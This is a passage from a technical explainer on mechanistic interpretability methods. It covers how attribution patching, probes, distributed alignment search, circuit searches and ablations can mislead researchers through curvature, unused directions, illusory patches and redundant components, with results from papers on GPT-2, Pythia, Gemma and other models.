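If the curvature changes smoothly between $a$ and $a'$, the remainder $\Phi$ is at most proportional to the cube of the length of $\delta$. The other term can be computed without building $H$. The researcher multiplies the gradient by $\delta$ and differentiates the result, which takes only one additional backward pass. Adding this term to $\hat{\Delta}$ gives the corrected estimate. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide $\delta$ into $K$ steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the error by a factor of $K^2$.

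The same term provides a warning score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

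On the Mary and John task, the correction partly fixed attribution patching's underestimate of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. The head's real effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, ranking it 27th, low enough that a search for a small circuit could easily leave it out. The head's warning score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

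Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The last column shows the error for a method that averages the gradient over ten points while changing one head at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
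|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

In Pythia-410M, a single step made the estimates much worse because the patch changed the activations too much for one quadratic curve to fit. Five steps removed the added error but improved only slightly on plain attribution patching. Step size alone probably doesn't explain the errors that remain there and in factual recall. With enough points, integrating the gradient along one head's path should give the head's exact effect, but in Pythia-410M the error was still 18.5% with 35 points, no better than with ten.

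The correction also fails on the saturated attention head above, if we apply each method to the attention weight itself:

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.0009 |
| One second-order step | −0.01 |
| Average of five gradients | −0.86 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.86 |
| Recomputed softmax | −0.9999 (exact) |

On the flat part of the curve, the second derivative is as tiny as the first. The warning score would still be 10, so a researcher would know not to trust the estimate.

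Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch, rather than from curvature at the patched component. They found that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature, and almost uncorrelated with it. Their finding doesn't contradict the saturation result, because they patched head outputs, which come after the softmax. Their results for neurons fit the argument less well. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched them after, which suggests that the activation function itself caused most of the error.

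Zhang and Wang's comparison with AtP\* is weak evidence. The error for attention heads in Pythia-410M was 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with one second-order step. But they had to reimplement AtP\*, and their description of GradDrop doesn't match the layer-by-layer procedure. Most of their tests also changed only one token, and none used a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

### Checking low scores with real patches

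Ablating a single component tests whether a low gradient estimate missed its effect. If the output changes, the estimate missed it. Otherwise, the null result needs another explanation. For example, a backup head can get a low score from both methods.

A large search has too many low-scoring components to ablate them all. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) run real patches on a small sample of components with both high and low scores, then add the sample's median error to every estimate they haven't checked. They do this because, on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They use the remaining patches on the components with the highest scores. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the highest-scoring components. Both approaches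 found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the correction helped more with accuracy than with finding missed neurons. Corrections learned on some prompts and applied to others were less reliable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the Mary and John task in Qwen2.5-7B.

Kramár and colleagues test whether the gradient estimate has missed any component with a large effect. They patch many random sets of components, then compare the average effect of sets that include a given component with that of sets that don't. A statistical test on the difference gives an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top of the gradient ranking. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. If two components can replace each other, patching both causes a loss that neither causes alone, and the calculation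 assigns part of that loss to each.

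## Can a feature be readable in the activations yet unused by the model?

If a researcher runs a real ablation with a suitable replacement value and a sound measure, and the output still doesn't change, the model may simply not use the feature. That can be hard to accept if the researcher found the feature with a probe, because the probe's accuracy looks like evidence that the feature matters.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. It learns a weight vector $w$ and predicts a property of the input from $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation. Training can produce any $w$ that separates the examples. Later components read $h$ through their own weights, which need not resemble $w$.

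Models contain plenty of information that they don't use. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix $W_{out}$ turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. If one attention head passes a feature to another through the stream, the neurons in the MLP layers between them will usually vary with that feature, even if those layers contribute nothing to the task. And because $W_{out}$ has fewer outputs than inputs, at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what the layer adds, so the rest of the model can't use them even though a probe can read them.

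*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) traces the experimental version of this point to amnesic probing, a 2021 method by Elazar and colleagues. Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had identified, measured the model's behaviour, and found that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of what it reads. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a study by Konrad and colleagues in which a probe could decode the moral framing of a question, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The direction that encoded the framing was nearly at right angles to the one that determined the verdict.

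### Taking a truth probe apart

A model can also use a probe's direction only partly. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for whether a statement is true, in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 model, instructed to answer deceptively. The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly (an area under the ROC curve of 0.98). They split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 SAE latents and ranked the latents by how closely the direction $d_i$ that each one writes aligned with the probe's weights, $|w \cdot d_i|$. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's "True" logit minus its "False" logit with respect to each latent's activation. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

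The researchers then ablated sets of 16 latents by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream, and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
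| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. They also made up more of the activation's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%), so a smaller disturbance doesn't explain why they flipped fewer answers.

Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so these results don't mean that the model ignores what the probe reads. The researchers found the most effective set of latents by trying to reproduce the probe's score, without using the model's answers. Judging latents by their alignment alone failed because it ignored how strongly they activate. The gap was also smaller when the researchers ranked latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, latents high in both rankings flipped 12.2%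 of answers, and latents high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5%.

The effective latents' contribution is less clear. In a test on 800 statements, the model first answered "True" to 710. Ablating the latents high in both rankings changed 86 of these answers to "False" and only 4 answers from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the latents carry the truth signal, but most possible flips were from "True" to "False". Subtracting a latent's whole contribution also removes anything it adds to every statement, such as a constant push towards "True". The study covers one model, one layer and one SAE, and a single feature can be spread over several latents.

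### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, define two kinds of direction that help explain such results. A direction is causally disconnected if setting the activation to any value along it leaves the output unchanged. The activation may still vary with a feature along that direction, which is why a probe can read it. A direction is dormant if values taken from other prompts hardly change the output, but some other value would change it substantially. (Researchers also call backup heads dormant, but in a different sense.)

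Suppose a two-dimensional activation is $(-1, 0)$ when a feature is absent and $(1, 0)$ when it is present, and the output is the second coordinate. A probe can read the feature perfectly from the first coordinate, but that coordinate is disconnected, so ablating it leaves the output at 0. The second coordinate is dormant because it is 0 on every real input, but changing it would change the output.

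Now take the direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the two coordinates, and patch along it from $(1,0)$ into $(-1,0)$. The two activations have values of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along $u$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,u$:

$$(-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,1)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1, although every real input gives an output of 0. The patch turns a difference along the disconnected coordinate into a change along the dormant one. Patching the whole activation gives $(1,0)$, and the output stays at 0. The rest of the change lies along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and patching that part alone gives an output of −1. The effects of the two partial patches, 1 and −1, add up to 0, which is the effect of the whole patch.

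The ablation's null result is correct, because the model does not use the feature here. A researcher who patches only along the diagonal would wrongly conclude that the model does use it and that the ablation result was mistaken.

### The position signal in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the output the researcher wants. The patch was meant to make GPT-2 small behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They trained one direction in the residual stream after layer 8, where the S-inhibition heads have already written the position signal, and another in the neurons of layer 8's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task.

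They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of 100% would make the two names equally likely on average, and a larger one would favour the wrong name. They also counted how often the model predicted the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP: reduction | MLP: wrong name | Stream: reduction | Stream: wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
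| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction, unread part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Unread part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, the unread part of the direction is the part that $W_{out}$ maps to zero. Every direction in the residual stream was readable by at least one later component, so for the residual stream the researchers used the part that does not affect the queries of the three name movers.

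The MLP direction behaves much like the diagonal in the example. Patching along it nearly halved the logit difference, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part that the model doesn't read. In the residual stream, all three patches that included the part read by the name movers had similar effects. The researchers tested both directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so the results were not just due to overfitting to the training prompts.

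They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, adding the change the patch caused in its output to the output of the real layer. The direction DAS found reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions probably exist in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer's neuron activations vary with the feature passing through the stream, and some combination of neurons can write to the direction that the later component reads.

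Their second experiment examined facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching along a learned MLP direction often replaced the correct answer with one from another prompt, but the effect disappeared when they removed the unread part of the direction. They also showed that ROME, a method for editing facts by changing an MLP layer's weights, has nearly the same effect as intervening along such a direction. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

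### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the effect as a fact about the geometry of representations. Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights do not read, so a direction that captures this variation will often have an unread component.

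Wu and colleagues also doubt that DAS found anything in the MLP. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but the model predicted the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. The logit difference can halve without changing the answer, for example when the answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model predicted the wrong name about 4% of the time with the patch in the MLP and about 70% with it in the residual stream. They concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about position. This conclusion goes too far, because the 4% measures the patch's effect on the answer, not what a probe could read. Makelov and colleagues had plotted the activations along the unread part of their direction, and the two name orders were clearly separated. They also defend the logit difference as a measure, because several components supply the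 position signal and one alone may not be able to change the answer.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only produce one particular answer and would probably fail on other facts. The Mary and John experiment doesn't have this weakness.

Wu and colleagues' most technical objection concerns the test of removing the unread part. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal, so patching it should count as a genuine intervention. But the direction $(0,0,1)$ also has an unread part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$. When Wu and colleagues removed it and patched with the remainder, $(0, 0.4,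 0.2)$, only 20% of the effect was left, so the test would classify this genuine direction as an illusion.

This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length restores the full effect. The test still fails in this network because the same procedure also restores the full effect for the illusory direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is a single number, so removing the unread part of any direction leaves only the direction that determines the output. The real MLP writes 768 numbers, so the test can tell directions apart there.

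Another possible explanation is that layer 8's MLP contains two signals about position that cancel, and that patching along one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, and that in their tiny network a change of coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one. They think cancellation is unlikely in GPT-2 because the effect appears even with random weights, and because strong signals that cancel almost exactly would have to be common. Their argument also assumes that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. The direction would be much harder to call illusory if coordinates could mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

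The null result from patching the whole layer holds under either description, because neither side claims that the MLP as a whole supplies the position signal in a normal run.

### Why learned directions exaggerate effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. As in attribution patching, they estimate the effect of patching the whole activation as $g \cdot \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations and $g$ the gradient of the output measure. For a patch along a direction $u$ of length one, the estimate is

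$$(g \cdot u)(u \cdot \delta)$$

In this estimate, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to that of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect that any direction can have is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g \cdot \delta + \|g\|\,\|\delta\|\big)$$

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between $g$ and $\delta$. In the two-dimensional example, $\delta = (2,0)$ and $g = (0,1)$. The whole patch has an effect of 0, and the best direction is the diagonal, with an effect of 1.

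DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which rewards a patch for making the desired answer more probable, so it tends to find directions with exaggerated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, where replacing the whole activation reproduces the other prompt's output exactly and so gives the true effect. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction could exceed the true effect, and DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Each model's median DAS effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the true effect. When they trained the same starting directions to match the true effect instead, the median difference from it was 3.0%.

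In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At one verb in a set of film reviews, patching Qwen2.5-0.5B's whole activation moved the output 9% as far as changing the entire prompt did, while DAS moved it 86% as far. Most of the difference came from attention, because the DAS patch made the last token attend more to the verb. Freezing the attention weights removed 89% of the effect.

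Training DAS to match the effect of changing the entire prompt did not fix the exaggeration inside the network, because a single location normally produces only part of that effect. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the researchers trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole activation at the same location.

Patching a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation even when the direction isn't illusory. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. In their tiny network, the illusory direction has the same effect as the whole activation. Comparing the two effects shows how much the training may have added, but it can't identify which direction the model uses.

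### Telling an unused feature from a redundant one

Patching a whole activation can also have no effect because another component carries the same signal. A single ablation gives the same null result in both cases, but other tests can separate them:

| Test | Unused feature | Redundant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate it alone | No change | Little or no change |
| Ablate it together with the other carrier | Same loss as ablating the other carrier alone | Larger loss |
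| Restore it alone in a corrupted run | No recovery | Recovery, if one carrier is enough |

The joint test requires guessing where the other carrier is. Tanyel and Ayvaz automated a limited version. They patched the whole activation at each location, first alone and then together with each of the other regions of the sentence in the same layer, and measured how much the location added. They used training prompts to choose the most favourable combination, then measured it on new prompts. At 4,300 locations, DAS had a significant effect even though the whole activation had no significant positive effect in its best combination. The upper confidence limit for the whole activation's contribution was typically 0.1% of the effect of changing the entire prompt. A single duplicate elsewhere in the same layer is therefore an unlikely explanation at most of these locations, but the test could miss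 a signal with three or more carriers.

For the restoration test, it is safest to restore the whole activation, because restoring a learned direction could activate a dormant one.

In an MLP layer, the weights can sometimes show that a feature is unused, without further runs. If $W_{out}$ maps a direction in the neurons to zero, no later component can read it on any prompt. Such a proof is rarely possible in the residual stream because so many components read from it. Researchers can usually show only that the model doesn't use the feature for the outputs and prompts they tested. For example, the truth probe's latents might affect other words in an answer even if removing them never changed "True" to "False".

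## Can one component be removed without loss because another carries the same signal?

An ablation is a form of but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. The test fails when an outcome has two causes and either alone is enough to produce it. If two components carry the same signal, ablating either one may change nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

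### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the bottle shatters. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, philosophers call this overdetermination. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock hits first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

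In a transformer, overdetermination means that two components both write the signal in the intact model. Preemption means that one component writes the signal and its activity prevents another from writing it. Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption.

Mueller also claims that ablating one component at a time finds the preempting cause, Suzy, and misses only the backup, Billy. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) models the story with equations in which Billy always hits the bottle if Suzy hasn't broken it. The bottle then breaks even without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test too. Backups in transformers usually make up for only part of the lost effect, so Heimersheim and Nanda expect ablation to still detect the first component.

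Preemption is easier to investigate once a researcher has found the first component, because they can ablate it and see which others begin to affect the output. With overdetermination, ablating one component at a time may not reveal any of the components involved.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways two senders, $A_1$ and $A_2$, can determine a receiver $B$. They built each as a one-layer toy transformer in which two attention heads write constants and the receiver applies a function to their sum, $x$. ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

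- AND: $B = \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, and each head writes 1.
- OR: $B = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, and each head writes 1.
- ADDER: $B = \text{ReLU}(x)$, and the heads write 1 and 1.5.

A sender is "on" if it has its clean activation and "off" if it has its corrupted one, which is zero here.

| $A_1$ | $A_2$ | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| off | on | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| on | off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
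| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and turns one sender off. Denoising starts in the bottom row and turns one on. The changes in $B$ are therefore:

| Gate | Noise $A_1$ | Noise $A_2$ | Denoise $A_1$ | Denoise $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 → 1.5 | 2.5 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1.5 |

Noising finds both senders of the AND and ADDER gates but neither sender of the OR gate, while denoising finds both senders of the OR and ADDER gates but neither sender of the AND gate. The AND and OR results swap because an OR gate is off only when $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both off, so it acts as an AND gate for the corrupted signal. Heimersheim and Nanda had already described this asymmetry, and Chen and colleagues worked out what it means for automated circuit searches, most of which use noising.

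Some searches can still find part of an OR gate. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, leaves a connection cut if cutting it made little difference. Cutting $A_1$ first changes nothing, so ACDC leaves it cut. Cutting $A_2$ then turns the receiver off, so ACDC keeps $A_2$. In the opposite order, it would have kept $A_1$. Edge Pruning, which learns a small set of connections to keep, also ends up with one sender, and its starting values determine which.

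EAP, the gradient-based search, finds neither sender. In the toy OR gate, the sum is 2, where the function is flat, so both senders get a score of zero. This resembles the saturation that AtP\* was designed to correct, but a more accurate estimate wouldn't help here because removing either sender alone really has no effect.

These results determine the smallest circuit that can pass each test. A faithful circuit needs every sender of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one sender of each OR gate. To test completeness, Chen and colleagues remove the circuit from the model and measure how badly the model does the task. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every sender of the OR and ADDER gates, but only one sender of each AND gate. A circuit can therefore pass the completeness test without containing every part that supports the behaviour.

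### Separating the gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tell the gates apart by running the same search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and comparing the two circuits. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

The labels can be wrong if the two searches use different thresholds. In the toy ADDER gate, $A_1$ changes the receiver by 1 in either direction. If the noising search keeps effects above 0.5 and the denoising search keeps effects above 1.2, only the noising circuit will contain $A_1$, and the method will label it AND. With the thresholds swapped, the label would be OR.

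Chen and colleagues measured this error on the Mary and John task by comparing a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140. The error was acceptable when the circuits were about the same size, so they matched the sizes in their other experiments. But if two circuits have exactly the same number of connections, the number of connections found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. Matching the sizes therefore makes the AND and OR counts more similar, regardless of how many of each the model contains.

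This makes the reported proportions hard to interpret. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and Edge Pruning gave far fewer OR connections, and Edge Pruning also gave few AND connections. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the proportions depend heavily on the search method. They found that ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

The labels were checked by removing one or two connections into the same receiver and measuring the change in KL divergence. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but that is weak evidence for the label, because a connection is labeled OR only if the noising search left it out.

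The roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads provide better evidence. The senders of an OR gate almost always had the same role. For example, several induction heads fed the same S-inhibition head. The senders of an AND gate usually had different roles that the receiver needed together, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head.

Chen and colleagues then combined noising and denoising in one search and tested it on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing noising circuits of the same size, as expected if the combined search had found more of the OR gates. The difference was largest for circuits found with EAP. When run alone, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning, and much more faithful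 than those from EAP. Denoising circuits were the least faithful. Chen and colleagues admit that it is difficult to show directly that the combined circuits are better, because they are not more faithful in general.

The combined search also gave more consistent results. Consistency was measured by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds and counting the connections on which each pair disagreed. At 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, noising circuits disagreed on 21.8 more connections than combined circuits for ACDC and 89.6 more for Edge Pruning. The difference was only 4.7 for EAP, which misses OR gates altogether.

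Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted different circuits for the same copying task, even when they repeated the search with tokens of similar frequency. An arbitrary choice between redundant connections may also explain these differences. The connections shared by most of their frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

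### Why denoising can miss a backup

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, and denoising finds both senders of an OR gate. This works for overdetermination, but it can fail for preemption because the two senders aren't independent.

Suppose that $A_2$ writes the signal only when $A_1$ doesn't. In the clean run $A_1$ is on, so $A_2$ doesn't write the signal. Denoising copies each component's activation from that run into the corrupted one. Copying $A_1$ restores the behaviour, but copying $A_2$ doesn't, because the copied activation lacks the signal. To see what $A_2$ can do, the researcher needs its activation from a run on the clean input with $A_1$ turned off.

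| Test | Either overdetermining component | First component in preemption | Its backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate it alone | No change | No change if the backup is perfect | No change |
| Ablate both | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Restore it alone from the clean run | Recovery | Recovery | No recovery |
| Restore it alone from a clean run without the other | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery |

Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. This could reveal a backup component that is normally inactive, provided the researcher injects a value the component would actually produce.

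The kind of ablation also matters. Chen and colleagues classify the connections from the three name movers to the output as an ADDER gate, although Wang and colleagues could remove all three heads with only a 5% drop in performance. The results probably differ because ACDC cuts only a name mover's connection to the output. Later heads still receive its signal, so the cut doesn't trigger the backups the way removing the whole head does.

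### Graded effects

Real components are rarely all-or-nothing. Suppose two senders each add 6 to a receiver's input, which is otherwise −3, and the receiver applies a logistic function to the total. Its output is then 0.9999 with both senders, 0.953 with one and 0.047 with neither. Ablating one sender lowers the output by 0.047, while restoring one in a run without either raises it by 0.905. The receiver is close to an OR gate, but noising alone would still reveal each sender if the measurement were sensitive enough.

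Whether an effect looks like an AND or an OR gate can also depend on the threshold the researcher chooses. In the toy ADDER gate, the receiver's value is 2.5 with both senders on, and 1 or 1.5 with only one. If the model gives the right answer whenever this value exceeds 0.8, either sender is enough, and accuracy behaves like an OR gate. With the same senders but a threshold of 2, the model needs both, and accuracy behaves like an AND gate. Mueller makes a similar point about circuit discovery, which converts continuous effects into a yes-or-no decision about whether a component belongs in the circuit.

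A clearer test compares the loss from removing two components together with the sum of their separate losses. The two are equal for an ADDER gate, while the joint loss is larger for an OR gate and smaller for an AND gate. The name movers and their backups fit the OR pattern. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing all of them lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by 1.30, while the separate losses add up to 0.67.

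"Redundancy" can also refer to the opposite pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablations in a model trained on data from individual cells. For all 20 pairs of related features, removing both had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The paper uses "redundant" for these features, but if two features could replace each other, removing both would have had more effect than that sum. The results look more like AND gates, or like damage that levels off.

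In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He argued that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) offers newer evidence from a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Oskin looked for small sets of MLP neurons and attention channels (single numbers in a head's output) that could produce the model's prediction when he zeroed all the others at that position. The median set contained 8 of the 46,080 neurons and channels, and random sets of the same size failed on all 115 predictions.

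Oskin then repeated the search from a random starting point. When both searches succeeded, the two sets typically shared about a third of their combined members, and a fifth of the pairs shared none. He concludes that the predictions are overdetermined.

His experiment shows that different sets can be sufficient, but not that they are redundant in the intact model. A set counted as sufficient if the correct token still ranked first, even by a tiny margin, so two sets with purely additive effects could both pass. The remaining components also recomputed their outputs after he zeroed the others, and those outputs may have included things they don't normally write. Some sets could therefore be backups rather than simultaneous causes.

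### The number of combinations

Testing every combination of components would find both kinds of redundancy, but $n$ components have $2^n - 1$ combinations. Three features need 7 ablations. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations in total. Testing only pairs can miss a signal that three components carry.

Mueller suggests using greedy searches as a compromise and testing more varied prompts. For example, one component might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, with both raising the scores of country names. They would look redundant on prompts that contain both kinds of term, but not on prompts that contain only one.

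A greedy search can stop before it finds the smallest faithful circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes that circuit from a locally minimal one, which stops being faithful if any single part is removed. Suppose a model can produce an answer through component $A$ alone or through $B$ and $C$ together. If the search removes $A$ first, it must keep both $B$ and $C$, even though $A$ alone would be a smaller circuit.

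Another way to check for a backup is to remove the first circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. In all four models tested, the second search recovered almost none of the behaviour. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit, although, according to the paper, the search could have missed redundancy spread over many connections.

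### Holding other components fixed

Philosophers have developed definitions of causation that handle the two rocks better than the but-for test. A widely used one, which Halpern proposed in 2015, allows the investigator to hold some variables at the values they actually had. A set of variables $X$ is a cause of the outcome $Y$ if there are other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$ such that

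$$Y(\text{do}(X = x',\; W = w)) \neq Y$$

and no smaller part of $X$ would do. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies this definition to neural networks.

In the preemption story, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's isn't. The equivalent experiment in a transformer is to ablate a name mover while freezing the backup heads at their original activations. Measuring the direct effect works the same way, but with all other components frozen.

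Freezing creates a situation that the model would never reach on its own, just as Billy never misses an unbroken bottle under the equations. Freezing also doesn't help with overdetermination, because it holds the other sender at its actual value, which is "on". In that case, the definition counts the two senders as a cause only together, which corresponds to ablating both.

Causes are harder to identify when they vary in degree. Dyrkolbotn imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given him nothing, changing her action alone would have saved him, so Halpern's definition doesn't count Jane as part of the cause. But if Julie's only alternative was half a dose, saving Bob would have required changing both actions, so Jane is part of the cause. Ablations have the same difficulty because the conclusion about a weak component can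 depend on whether a stronger one is zeroed or replaced with its mean.

Dyrkolbotn proposes calling a possible cause preempted only if something shows that it was blocked. For a transformer, this suggests checking whether the supposed backup already writes the signal in the intact model. If it does, overdetermination is a better description than preemption. Even then, the backup may affect a component that reads the signal without affecting the output, because causal dependence does not always carry through a chain of steps.

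Halpern's definition also classifies a component only as a cause or not a cause. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives it a score of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that component. Two interchangeable components would each score 1/2, and three would each score 1/3.

Finding the right variables to change or hold fixed can again require searching exponentially many sets. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, instead sample these sets and average how much the outcome depends on the candidate across them. This gives a graded score, and the researcher can choose how much computation to use. But if only a few sets reveal the dependence, the sample may miss them, and in the worst case finding them takes as much work as trying every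 set.

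## Has the ablation removed the whole feature?

A second copy of a signal can be in another component or in the same activation vector as the part that the researcher removed. The second case is a particular risk with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because the researcher removes an SAE unit to test a feature of the model, and the unit may not match the feature.

### What ablating a latent removes

An SAE rewrites an activation $h$ as

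$$h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $z_i$ is how strongly latent $i$ is active, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to rebuild. To ablate latent $j$, the researcher subtracts its term and runs the rest of the model on the result:

$$h' = h - z_j d_j$$

Now suppose the model represents a feature along a direction $u$ of length one. The amount of the feature in the activation is

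$$h \cdot u = b \cdot u + \sum_i z_i (d_i \cdot u) + \varepsilon \cdot u$$

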